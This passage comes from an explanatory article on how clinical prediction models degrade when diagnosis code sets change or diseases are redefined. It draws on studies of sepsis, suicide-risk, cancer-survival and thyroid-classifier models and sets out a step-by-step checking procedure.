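The AUROC falls only when the order of patients changes. An older patient without diabetes, with log-odds of −1.5, ranks below the diabetic patient before the switch and above them afterwards. If only the diabetic patient is then admitted to hospital, the model now ranks that pair wrongly. Two diabetic patients whose log-odds both fall by 0.8 keep their order, so a model can underestimate the risk of a whole group while its AUROC falls only a little.

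The loss can also take years to appear. A model that reads five years of history still finds the ICD-9-CM code for a patient diagnosed in 2014, but never finds one for a patient diagnosed in 2016. A test in the first weeks after a switch will miss most of the loss.

A change of codes can break both a model's inputs and its label, and each needs a separate check. An input defined only by new codes is 0 for everyone in the old training data, so the model learns nothing about that input before it becomes nonzero after the switch. If the phenotype rule for the label lists only ICD-9-CM codes, the data after the switch contain no positive cases, so every alert counts as false and the AUROC is undefined.

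Most software that assigns codes to clinical notes has one output for each code in a fixed list, so a model built for ICD-9-CM cannot produce an ICD-10-CM code. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, instead built a model that reads the written description of each code alongside the note, which let them train it on both ICD-9 and ICD-10 records from a Boston hospital. On about 18,000 rare ICD-10 codes, adding the ICD-9 records raised the F1 score from 8.4 to 10.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of right codes that the model finds. The old records helped even though fewer than a quarter of ICD-9-CM codes have an exact match in ICD-10-CM, but a score of 10.7 still means that the model gets most rare codes wrong or misses them.

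### The Boston sepsis experiment

The best-known test of a model across the US switch came from a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the news site STAT, and *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. The team used MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. The models used 24 hours of a patient's data to predict whether sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, would begin six hours later.

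The team could not get the commercial products, so it rebuilt them from published lists of inputs. The Epic-style set had more than 40 kinds of input, including laboratory results, drug orders and nine chronic conditions that the team identified from ICD codes. The other set, modeled on a product from the company Dascena, had only age and six vital signs. For each set, the team trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hourly measurements in sequence.

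The team trained each model on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on held-out patients from those years and on everyone from later years. It also trained and tested models on a random split of patients from all years, as most developers do. Finally, the team removed the nine coded conditions from the Epic-style set and trained again. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

| Model | Random split | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
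|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Epic-style inputs | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Recurrent network, same without ICD codes | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic-style inputs | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, same without ICD codes | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Recurrent network, vital signs and age | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
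| Logistic regression, vital signs and age | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The recurrent network with ICD codes was steady until 2013, fell in the block of years that contains the switch, and ended up barely better than guessing. Its AUROC dropped by 0.204 over the whole period, compared with 0.045 for the same network without the codes. On the random split, the codes raised the AUROC by only 0.004, to 0.787, and a developer who looked only at that split would have had no reason to suspect them.

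The random split also favors the model by giving it twelve years of training data instead of three. Part of the gap between 0.787 and the first block's 0.729 probably comes from having more patients to learn from.

The logistic regression's performance in predicting sepsis fell from 0.706 to 0.626 with the codes and from 0.715 to 0.633 without them. Since the drop was about the same either way, something other than the codes made sepsis harder to predict with the old weights.

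Yang and colleagues looked for that other cause in the hospital's clinical practice. By the last three years, the average onset of sepsis had moved from 9 to 12 hours after arrival in intensive care. Staff were taking fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours, while their use of antibiotics had hardly changed. The number of screening samples for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. Because Sepsis-3 depends on cultures, a change in sampling changes the labelled onset time even if patients fall ill at the same time as before.

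Clinicians the team interviewed suggested that new hospital partnerships had changed the mix of patients. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022), the medical centre acquired several hospitals in the period, including Lahey Health in 2019. But the 2019 deal could have affected only the end of the data, and the model had already failed by 2016.

The team ran two further predictions using only demographic details and 141 kinds of bedside measurement, with no diagnosis codes. The recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.564 for predicting a stay of at least three days in intensive care, but rose from 0.745 to 0.777 for predicting death there. Length of stay depends much more than death does on how a hospital manages its beds and discharges. A model can therefore lose accuracy because hospital practice affects what it predicts, even when no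 code has changed.

### Why the network failed and the regression did not

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the first years of data containing only ICD-9 codes, which left models trained on those years unable to use ICD-10 codes. The code list in their appendix suggests a more specific fault. It has only ICD-10 codes for diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and kidney disease, but codes from both sets for HIV, obesity, coronary artery disease and liver disease. If the team built its inputs from this list, five of the nine conditions were blank for every patient in training and appeared only years later, the reverse of the diabetes example above.

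The two kinds of model may have differed because of how they handle an input that is always 0 in training. In a logistic regression, the weight on such an input stays where it started, usually close to zero, so little happens when the input becomes 1. The network used batch normalization, which rescales values by how much they varied in training. If it rescaled the raw inputs, one that never varied could become very large the first time it was 1, and the later layers would receive values unlike any in training. The team did not test this explanation, but others can, because the code is public.

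The experiment shows what a switch can do to a model when nobody has fully translated its inputs, but not how Epic's or Dascena's products performed. Hospitals may also retrain their models, as Yang and colleagues point out. KFF Health News' *Warnings Over Falling Accuracy Of Health Care Algorithms*, a digest of the STAT investigation, repeated a broader warning that such drift could make AI do more harm than good in many hospitals. The experiment used one hospital's records and a set of reconstructions, so it cannot support a claim about many hospitals, but it does show that the danger is real.

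### Other models that broke on a date

MIMIC-IV gives each patient only a three-year range of dates, so the Boston experiment cannot show the month in which the network failed. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, a study of heart failure and stroke, reports the monthly AUROC of a neural network trained on patients up to the end of 2013. The AUROC declined slowly at first, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015. Recorded rates of some diseases jumped at the same time, as they did in the insurance claims that Ellis and colleagues studied, so the drop may come from changes in the inputs, the outcome or both.

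Cancer registries have retired whole coding schemes. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, predicted five-year survival for 457,695 US patients with lung cancer, using records that begin in 1975. In 1983, the registries introduced a set of fields for the extent of the disease. They replaced it with a more detailed set by 1988 and removed that set in 2003. Each new set made newly trained models much better, but models that depended on a set lost accuracy when the registries retired it.

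The team simulated putting a model into use every year and tested each one on all later years. It compared models trained on the latest four years with models trained on all data up to that date. By the 1990s, the four-year models were trained only on the 1988 fields, and their performance fell sharply in 2003. The models trained on the full history avoided this drop, probably because they had also learned to predict survival from older fields that were still present.

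Recent data were better in only one of the team's eight prediction problems, deaths from COVID-19 in a national dataset, where the disease was changing quickly and there were few inputs and many patients. Developers who expect codes to be added and removed have reason to keep data from older years, but should check whether this helps on their own data.

The simplest models often kept their performance longest. On a random split for lung cancer, a neural network had the best AUROC, 0.898 against 0.894 for logistic regression. Once the models were more than about four years old, logistic regression did better. Few developers would discover this, because they rarely test models over time. Zhou and colleagues checked all 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that none evaluated its model over time.

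### Suicide-risk models that held up

The most reassuring evidence comes from models that estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the 90 days after a clinic visit. Researchers developed them on visits from 2009 to mid-2015 in seven US health systems. In *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data*, Walker and colleagues (2021) ran the unchanged models on about 6.4 million visits between October 2015 and September 2017, all after the switch.

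The model's inputs and outcome both depended on diagnosis codes. The outcome was an injury or poisoning coded as self-harm or as having undetermined intent, and the team rewrote that definition in ICD-10-CM. The AUROC was 0.862 for visits to mental health specialists and 0.864 for other visits, compared with 0.851 and 0.853 in the original work.

The records themselves had changed considerably. The share of specialist visits by patients with an anxiety disorder recorded in the previous five years rose from 62% to 80%, and the share for personality disorders rose from 6% to 16%. Clinicians used a standard depression questionnaire more than twice as often. The rate of suicide attempts stayed about the same.

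The models still ranked patients well, but they overstated the highest risks. Among the 0.5% of specialist visits with the highest scores, the average predicted risk was 17.4% and the observed rate was 12.0%. For the next 0.5%, the figures were 9.0% and 7.2%, and for most other visits they nearly matched. More frequent recording of psychiatric diagnoses would push scores up, although Walker and colleagues did not establish the cause. The error would not matter to a clinic that offers extra help to the top 1% of patients, but a clinic that acts whenever the predicted risk passes 15% would call in some patients whose real risk is below that.

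A companion model for death by suicide did worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.861 to 0.806 for specialist visits and from 0.833 to 0.804 for the others. The switch cannot have affected how the deaths were coded, since death certificates already used ICD-10, and all the model's code-based inputs also appeared in the models for attempts. The team offers other explanations, including that deaths are so rare that the original model may have fitted chance patterns in the training data. The new sample included only 356 deaths. If the team had studied this model alone, it might easily have blamed the change of codes for the fall.

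A weakness of this test is that the models use five years of patient history, so a prediction made at a visit in September 2017 still drew on about three years of ICD-9-CM records and two of ICD-10-CM. *Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery* (Simon, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) followed a similar model for longer, over about 13.1 million visits from late 2015 to 2019 in four health systems. The model's AUROC stayed between 0.840 and 0.849, compared with 0.851 originally. If that model also uses five years of history, its predictions at the end of 2019 drew on less than a year of ICD-9-CM records.

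Gregory Simon, who led the work on the original models, is an author of both papers. Both groups tested the models in health systems similar to those that supplied the training data, so the results may not hold at other hospitals.

### Comorbidity scores rebuilt in Canada

British Columbia moved its hospitals to ICD-10 in 2001, and researchers there faced the same problem with comorbidity indices, lists of coexisting illnesses that help predict death. The Charlson index has 17 conditions and the Elixhauser measure has 30.

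*ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* (Evans and Quan, 2006) describes a careful translation into ICD-10 of nine conditions that predict death after a heart attack. Two coders separately searched ICD-10 for codes that matched each clinical term, then repeated the search using the ICD-9-CM descriptions. Four physicians reviewed the merged list, and a fifth settled disagreements.

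The team then checked the result against medical charts. Alberta hospitals had coded a sample of 4,008 charts in ICD-10, and coders recoded the same charts in ICD-9, so any difference between the two versions came from the coding, not the patients. In the 193 charts of heart attack patients, the two versions found about the same share of true cases for each condition. That share ranged from 7% to 100%, depending on the condition, so a successful translation can still miss many of the same cases that the old codes missed.

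Among 49,861 heart attack patients in British Columbia's records, models predicting death within 30 days or a year had an AUROC of 0.82 with ICD-9 data and 0.81 with ICD-10 data. In *Risk adjustment performance of Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidities*, Li, Evans and colleagues (2008) compared the two general indices in five groups of patients, such as people with heart failure or stroke, and found differences of at most 0.04. A clinical registry study, *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data*, reported an AUROC of 0.784 with ICD-9-CM and 0.788 with ICD-10.

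Both British Columbia studies fitted one set of regressions to the ICD-9 years and another to the ICD-10 years, so neither tested whether a frozen model survives the switch. This matters because recorded rates changed between the two periods. Among patients who had heart bypass surgery, the share with a recorded heart attack fell from 36.1% to 19.3%, and among heart failure patients, diabetes with complications rose from 1.8% to 4.2%. Refitting can give such a condition a new weight, but a frozen model would apply the old weight to a different set of people.

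The Canadian work does show that the conditions can be expressed in the new codes without losing much of what they reveal about a patient's risk. But British Columbia trained its coders intensively before the switch and reviewed data quality after the first year, so a hospital system that did neither might get a worse result.

### What the survivors have in common

All the models that held up used conditions as inputs instead of individual codes, and somebody had defined each condition in the new code set before running the model. "Depressive disorder in the past five years" means roughly the same in both versions, but an input defined by a single ICD-9-CM code has no meaning after the switch. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor et al., 2019) found a similar benefit from grouping raw inputs into clinical concepts when a hospital replaced its record software.

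The suicide-risk models also had plenty of other information to use, such as prescriptions, earlier emergency visits, age and questionnaire scores. The vital-signs network in Boston required no such substitutes and had the smallest loss of any model there.

Nobody has shown which of these features protects a model from a change of codes. The suicide-risk models were regressions trained on millions of visits, while the Boston network was trained on three years of data from one hospital, so the amount of data and the type of model could also explain the contrast. A direct test would be to rerun the Boston network with complete and properly translated code lists. If it still failed, the cause would probably be the network itself.

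### Comparing the old model with a refitted one

Suppose a model's AUROC was 0.80 in 2014 and 0.74 in 2016. The switch in codes may have made the model worse, or the patients of 2016 may be harder to tell apart, in which case no model would reach 0.80. Researchers can find out by training a second model on 2016 data and testing both on the same 2016 patients, whom neither has seen. If the new model also gets 0.74, retraining will not help, but if it gets 0.82, the old model is out of date.

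Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, made this comparison their definition of a shift:

shift = AUROC of the new model on new data − AUROC of the old model on new data

A task has shifted if this difference is greater than zero by more than chance would produce. The team uses a permutation test to estimate how often a difference that large would appear if the two models were equally good. It then corrects for the large number of tests and ignores differences of 0.01 or less as too small to matter in a clinic.

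The team applied the test to insurance claims for more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It chose 242 outcomes, made up of 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of procedure. For each outcome and year, logistic regressions used the past 30 days of records to predict whether the outcome would occur in the next three months. Comparing each year with the one before gave 1,010 tasks.

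Of these, 98 (9.7%) had shifted for the population as a whole, and 62 of the 98 were in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people used health care. Among the 36 earlier shifts, 32 concerned laboratory results. So from one year to the next, most old models did about as well as new ones. But the team tested diagnoses only from 2017 onwards, so the study cannot show how the 2015 switch affected predictions of a diagnosis.

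The simpler check, which compares the old model's AUROC on old and new data, flagged 72 tasks, but 35 of them had not shifted under the team's definition. One was a blood-clotting test in 2018, where the 2017 model did worse than it had the year before but a new model did no better. The simpler check also missed 61 of the 98 real shifts. One was colonoscopy in 2020, where the 2019 model had a higher AUROC than it had in 2019 but a model trained on 2020 data did far better.

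Simon and colleagues trained a new suicide-risk model for each year from 2015 to 2019. These models had AUROCs of 0.790 to 0.853, no better than the old model's, so keeping the old model was reasonable. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on 2017–2019 data alone, so their figures don't show whether the old model had gone out of date or the prediction had become harder.

### Shifts hidden in subgroups

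Ji and colleagues found that 93% of the tasks had at least one subgroup in which the old model was out of date. To find a subgroup, they marked each patient for whom the old model predicted worse than the new one and trained a decision tree to recognise such patients. They then tested both models on held-out patients in that subgroup.

The 93% figure needs careful interpretation because the method searches thousands of possible inputs for the patients on whom the old model performs worst. The tree may also use the outcome itself, so a subgroup can be something like "people aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer", which a hospital cannot identify in advance. Testing on held-out patients protects against chance findings but does not remove these limits. The result is still a good reason to look beyond the overall AUROC, since a model can perform acceptably across all patients but fail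 those with several coded illnesses.

Some shifts came from payment rules. In 2019 the share of heart failure patients with an inpatient consultation recorded in the following three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, around the time Medicare stopped paying for them. In 2020, claims for diabetes fell while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose. The team inferred that people were as ill as before but were seeing doctors less often.

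### The kidney test that changed its name

One of the laboratory shifts had the same cause as a code change. In 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in the claims data replaced an older formula for kidney function, MDRD, with the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. The records stored results from each formula under separate names, with different versions for race, so what a doctor would regard as one finding, kidney function below 60, became six outcomes. Four of the six showed a shift.

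A model trained in 2017 to predict a low MDRD result could correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys in 2018 and still be marked wrong, because the laboratory now recorded the low result under CKD-EPI. The 2017 model for the CKD-EPI outcome had learned from the few laboratories that switched to CKD-EPI early, and it missed many of the low results recorded under CKD-EPI a year later.

Ji and colleagues kept the same type of model but merged the six outcomes into one, which occurred in a steady 2.5% to 3.1% of cases across the years. With this label, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients, so the apparent decline had come entirely from the labels.

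The combined label treats two slightly different definitions as one, a drawback that does not show up in this result. Merging them is acceptable for a warning that a patient may have kidney disease, but less so for a decision that depends on the exact figure.

### Running the test at a code change

A team that faces a switch can combine these methods:

1. Freeze the current model and save the code lists it uses.
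2. For each coded input, plot the share of patients with a 1 month by month, across the date of the change. An input that drops to zero or appears from nowhere still needs a translation. Albu and colleagues also warn of a period in which diagnosis codes may be missing altogether.
3. Count the positive cases in the same way, to find out whether the target has survived.
4. Score the new patients with the frozen model, using the codes exactly as the live system will receive them.
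5. Train a new model of the same type on some of the new patients, and compare the two models on the rest.
6. Train another version on the old data without any coded inputs. If it does better on new patients than the frozen model, the codes are doing harm.
7. Compare predicted with observed risks, especially for the highest scores, where the suicide-risk models went wrong.
8. Repeat the comparisons for patients with several coded illnesses and for patients whose records begin after the change.
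9. Run the test again when no old codes remain in the period of history that the model reads.

Comparing the old model with a refitted one can mislead if the refitted model has too little data to learn from. Three months after a switch, there may be few positive cases, and coders are still learning the new codes, so a new model may do no better than an outdated one. Equal performance at that stage is weak evidence that the old model is sound.

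The comparison also has to wait for outcomes, which takes three months for the insurance claims and five years for cancer survival. Records with both sets of codes, like the Alberta charts or the 10,000 French hospital stays planned for ICD-11, allow a check before the switch takes effect. The team runs the frozen model on each patient twice, once with each set of codes, and looks for scores that change. The patient is the same in both runs, so any change comes from the codes.

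## Judging a model after a disease is redefined

When experts redefine a disease, a model's inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes, so the same output for the same patient can be right one day and wrong the next. Monthly plots can expose a change of code set, which can take away inputs and make their columns drop to zero, but they show nothing unusual when only the disease definition changes.

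### A thyroid tumour that stopped being cancer

A thyroid nodule is a lump in the thyroid, a hormone-producing gland at the front of the neck. Doctors draw cells out of the nodule with a fine needle, and a pathologist examines them. In 15% to 30% of nodules, the pathologist can't tell from the cells whether the lump is cancer. Pathologists sort these samples into groups, including "atypia of undetermined significance" (AUS) and "suspicious for a follicular neoplasm" (SFN). Many patients with these results used to have surgery to find out whether they had cancer.

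In 2011 the company Veracyte began selling a test to reduce the number of these operations. The Afirma Gene Expression Classifier measures the activity of 167 genes in the needle sample and reports the nodule as "benign" or "suspicious". Most patients with a benign result can avoid surgery. The test is judged against the diagnosis a pathologist makes after a surgeon removes the nodule.

One of the cancers in that standard was the noninvasive follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma, a tumour that has not grown beyond its own boundary. It turned out to be very slow to cause harm. In 2016 an international group of pathologists dropped the word "carcinoma" and renamed it "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. A pathologist would have reported the same slide as cancer in 2015 and as NIFTP in 2017.

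*The impact of noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features* (2017) measured how this change affected the test. The classifier had already assessed 384 uncertain samples, 304 AUS and 80 SFN, and called half of the AUS samples and 63% of the SFN samples suspicious. The researchers then reviewed the tissue from surgery and relabelled the tumours that met the new criteria. The PPV fell from 42% to 24% for AUS nodules and from 23% to 13% for SFN nodules, although the classifier and its results had not changed.

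Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had found the same weakness in an earlier series, described in *Noninvasive Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma and the Afirma Gene-Expression Classifier* (2016). Surgeons had removed 63 nodules with a suspicious result, of which 22 were carcinomas under the old criteria. Of those 22, 14 were of the noninvasive type. The table converts both studies to counts per 100 suspicious results.

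| Per 100 suspicious results | AUS nodules | SFN nodules | Brigham series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer under the old criteria | 42 | 23 | 35 |
| Relabelled as NIFTP | 18 | 10 | 22 |
| Still cancer | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Not cancer under either | 58 | 77 | 65 |

When a redefinition only removes cases, the new PPV follows from the old one:

new PPV = old PPV × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of the model's correct positives that lose the label. It is about 43% for both AUS and SFN nodules, and 64% in the Brigham series. When a panel only adds cases, as the American cardiologists did with hypertension in 2017, an unchanged model's PPV can only rise or stay the same. A vendor that reports a higher PPV than before should therefore say which definition each figure uses.

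### What the fall in PPV leaves out

Most doctors ordered the classifier to rule cancer out, and PPV doesn't measure how well it does that. The relevant figure is the negative predictive value, the share of benign results that are correct, which was 94% to 95% in the test's first validation. Removing NIFTP from the list of cancers can raise this value but not lower it, because some of the cancers the test missed may no longer count as cancers. The redefinition therefore didn't make the test less useful for ruling cancer out.

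PPV also fell partly because there were fewer cancers to find. Half of the AUS samples were suspicious, so take 100 suspicious and 100 benign results, and suppose that 5 of the benign ones were wrong, in line with the first validation. Under the old criteria, 47 of the 200 nodules were cancers, or 23.5%, and a suspicious result raised the chance to 42%, or 1.8 times the base rate. Under the new criteria, 24 to 29 cancers remain, or 12% to 14.5%, depending on how many of the 5 were really NIFTP. A suspicious result then raises the chance by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0, so the classifier concentrates cancers about as well as before. An auditor who reports a new PPV should report the new base rate with it.

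### The reply: count cancer and NIFTP together

Later validations often addressed this problem by counting NIFTP as a positive case. The reasoning is that a test should refer these patients to a surgeon, because the recommended treatment is to remove the half of the thyroid that contains the NIFTP. When NIFTP is counted as positive, the AUS figure returns to 42%.

One US medical centre used this rule to compare the classifier with its successor, the Afirma Gene Sequencing Classifier, which Veracyte built to raise the PPV. With NIFTP counted as positive, 51 of the 153 nodules that the old test classed as suspicious were positive (33%), compared with 15 of 25 for the new test (60%). NIFTP made up 6 of the 51 and 1 of the 15, so counting it as negative lowers the figures to 29% and 56%. The new test has the higher PPV under either rule, but comparing its 60% with the 24% from the 2017 study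 would overstate the improvement, because part of the difference comes from the change in counting.

A pathologist can diagnose NIFTP only after checking the whole edge of the removed tumour for invasion, so everyone with the diagnosis has already had surgery. This weakens the argument for counting NIFTP as a success for the classifier because NIFTP and cancer both lead to surgery. They do so partly because no earlier test can tell them apart. If one could, doctors might decide to watch some NIFTP tumours instead of removing them, and counting these tumours as successes would then raise the classifier's score for causing operations.

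How much the surgeon removes also matters, because people who lose the whole gland need hormone tablets for life, while many who lose half do not. In the 2017 study, 68% of patients with an AUS nodule and a suspicious result had the whole thyroid removed, compared with 49% of similar patients before the test was in use. At the centre that compared the two versions, 153 patients had surgery after a suspicious result from the older test. Of these, 99 lost the whole gland, and at most 45 of the 153 had cancer under the new criteria, so at least 54 people lost the whole gland without having cancer in the tested nodule. Some will have had other reasons for the full operation, such as disease on both sides of the neck. The Brigham team suggested that surgeons consider removing only half the gland after a suspicious result on an AUS or SFN nodule.

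### SOFA-2 and the sepsis label

A definition can also change because one of its parts does. Sepsis-3 requires a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure that dates from 1996. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, published by Ranzani, Singer and colleagues on 29 October 2025, introduced a replacement. A panel of experts proposed changes over several rounds, and the team tested them on 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. SOFA-2 predicted death in intensive care slightly better than the original, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.77. The wording of Sepsis-3 stayed the same, but a program that computes it could now use either score.

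Two invented patients with suspected infections show how the label changes. Both start with a score of 0 and have normal results except those given here.

- A man who weighs 120 kg passes 55 mL of urine an hour for twelve hours. SOFA-2 adjusts for weight, and anything below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour for that long earns 2 points, so he has sepsis. The original score counts urine only when it falls below 500 mL a day. He is on course for 1,320 mL, so under the original score he does not have sepsis.
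- A woman's ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen falls to 290 mmHg, and she needs no breathing support. The original score gives 2 points for a ratio below 300, so she has sepsis. SOFA-2 gives 1 point until the ratio reaches 225, so she does not.

In *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied both versions of the score to 74,615 adults with suspected infection in three intensive care databases, two American and one Dutch. The versions agreed on 89.62% of patients.

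| Sepsis under | Patients | Share | Died in intensive care | Died in hospital (US databases only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 33,701 | 45.17% | 15.63% | 20.84% |
| SOFA-2 only | 5,103 | 6.84% | 9.23% | 14.25% |
| Original SOFA only | 2,646 | 3.54% | 8.31% | 13.95% |
| Neither | 33,165 | 44.45% | 6.71% | 10.36% |

Most of the disagreement between the original SOFA score and SOFA-2 over who had sepsis came from the lung and kidney scores. Doses of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, also contributed among patients who had sepsis only under the original score. A low dose earns 3 points under the original score and 2 under SOFA-2.

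The number of patients with sepsis rose from 36,347 to 38,804, an increase of about 7%, with no change in anybody's health.

### What a perfect model of the old label would score

Before testing any model, a team can use these counts to calculate how a model that perfectly reproduced the original Sepsis-3 label would score against the SOFA-2 label.

- Sensitivity: 33,701 ÷ (33,701 + 5,103) = 86.8%
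- PPV: 33,701 ÷ (33,701 + 2,646) = 92.7%
- Specificity: 33,165 ÷ (33,165 + 2,646) = 92.6%

A model that reproduced the old label perfectly would still miss about one in eight of the cases under SOFA-2. If it gave only a yes or a no, its AUROC would be the average of its sensitivity and specificity, about 0.90. If a vendor reports both a sensitivity above 87% and a PPV above 93% against SOFA-2 for a model trained on the old label, on patients like these, someone should ask how it outperformed a perfect copy of that label.

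An imperfect model can lose much less performance than a perfect one when the label changes. Suppose a model flags 60% of the patients who have sepsis under both scores, 40% of those who have it under only one, and 15% of those who have it under neither. When the new label replaces the old one, the model's sensitivity falls from 58.5% to 57.4%, but its PPV rises from 75% to 79% because the new label adds more patients than it removes. The ceiling measures how far apart the two labels are, but only a test on relabelled patients can show how a particular model's performance changes.

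The ceiling also differs between hospitals. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, studied 516 patients with suspected infection at an emergency centre in Chongqing, China. The number with sepsis fell from 269 under the original score to 249 under SOFA-2, and all 249 were among the original 269. A perfect model of the old label would have caught every new case there, with a PPV of 92.6%. These patients were less ill than those in intensive care, and the number who scored 1 point for their lungs fell from 153 to 93, while the number who scored 0 rose from 221 to 336. Qin and colleagues also used the worst values from the first 24 hours, while Zhu and colleagues recalculated the scores every hour. To find its own ceiling, a hospital has to run both scores on its own records.

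SOFA-2 also changes when sepsis is judged to begin. Among the 33,701 patients with sepsis under both scores, 61% met the two definitions in the same hour. SOFA-2 put the onset earlier for 23% and later for 16%. An alert for any of these 39% has a different lead time under the new score, and a few alerts that used to come before the onset will now come after it.

### Whether the new label is better

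Zhu and colleagues advise hospitals to calculate both scores until experts agree on updated sepsis criteria. The mortality figures support this advice. The patients SOFA-2 adds and the patients it drops died in hospital at almost the same rate, 14.25% and 13.95%, and both groups died more often than patients who had sepsis under neither score. If the dropped patients had simply been mislabelled, they should have died about as often as patients without sepsis. In the Dutch database, however, neither group's death rate in intensive care differed significantly from that of patients without sepsis.

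Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026) are more willing to switch to SOFA-2. They also found more sepsis under the new score (49.0% against 45.5%), in 11,669 admissions to three Chinese hospitals and a further 29,811 from Boston. They suggested that hospitals could consider using it and that the 2-point cutoff may not need adjusting, partly because mortality did not differ significantly between patients with sepsis under the old score and those with sepsis under the new one. That comparison is weak because the two groups consist mostly of the same people. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues is more informative because it separates out the patients who met the sepsis criteria under only one score.

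Lower totals under SOFA-2 do not necessarily mean fewer sepsis cases. In a subset of 289,000 US patients in the development study, Ranzani and colleagues found that the total was the same under SOFA and SOFA-2 for 49%, higher under SOFA-2 for 11% and lower for 40%. A patient who scores 9 under SOFA and 6 under SOFA-2 still has sepsis if their usual score was 0, because the label requires a rise of only 2 points. Ranzani and colleagues also report that 13.5% of the patients who scored higher under SOFA-2 died in intensive care, against 8.6% of those who scored lower, and take this as a sign that SOFA-2 fits organ failure better.

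In *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, a Japanese team (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by holding one score fixed, using 134,528 intensive care admissions. Among patients with identical original scores, 9.5% died in intensive care if SOFA-2 was at least 2 points higher and 3.4% if it was at least 2 points lower, so the new score adds information. But among patients with identical SOFA-2 scores, 9.0% died if the original score was at least 2 points higher and 5.0% if it was at least 2 points lower, so the new score does not capture everything useful in the old one. Half of the patients in the group with 9.0% mortality were on noradrenaline, compared with 5% in the group with 5.0% mortality, which suggests that SOFA-2 may now give too few points for the drug.

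*Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* reports that when SOFA-2 came out, it had been evaluated in intensive care patients in general but not specifically in patients with sepsis. Many sepsis alerts fire outside intensive care, and Ranzani and colleagues caution that they did not test SOFA-2 there. Ryoo (2025), in *Updated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, an editorial from an emergency department in Seoul, points out that the scores for three of the six organs depend on laboratory results that arrive late, and that staff often can't tell exactly how much oxygen a struggling patient is breathing in.

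### When old records cannot supply the new label

For sepsis, a programmer can recompute the label from stored measurements, but for NIFTP, a pathologist has to re-examine the slides. Brain tumours are harder still to relabel, because their categories now depend partly on genetics. WHO's 2021 classification restricted the name "glioblastoma", the most aggressive common brain cancer in adults, to tumours without a mutation in the IDH genes. Tumours formerly called glioblastoma that have the mutation became a grade of astrocytoma, a related tumour with a better outlook. Conversely, some tumours that look less aggressive under the microscope now count as glioblastoma if they have certain genetic changes.

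Suppose a team trained a model to recognise glioblastoma on brain scans using labels from before 2021. To find the model's old-label ceiling, the team needs the IDH status of each tumour and, for the milder-looking ones, the other genetic results. If the hospital never ran those tests and kept no tissue, the team can't determine the new label. Leaving those patients out could bias the estimate, because tested patients may differ from the rest, for instance by being younger or treated at larger hospitals.

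Other models also use old labels as inputs. Someone who had a noninvasive thyroid tumour removed in 2014 may still have a cancer code in their record. A model that uses "history of cancer" as a feature will treat that person as a cancer survivor, but will treat a person with the same tumour in 2018 as someone who never had cancer.

### A new name for polycystic ovary syndrome

Not every announcement of this kind moves patients into or out of a diagnosis. In May 2026, polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), which affects about one in eight women, was renamed polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (PMOS) after a 14-year process that drew on more than 14,000 patients and health professionals. In *Polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, the new name for polycystic ovary syndrome*, Teede, Bahri Khomami and colleagues (2026) explain that the old name wrongly pointed to cysts, and that the new one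 describes a disorder of hormones, metabolism and the ovaries.

The diagnostic criteria did not change when PCOS was renamed PMOS. MCHRI's *Terminology Update* (2026), from the Monash University centre behind the international guideline, notes that the guideline now uses the new term but that its recommendations and content are unchanged. Women who had PCOS in April therefore had the same condition in June, under the name PMOS. For a model whose label is a diagnosis code, the old-label ceiling is 100% as long as the code keeps its meaning, and the model should be tested as it would be after a code change.

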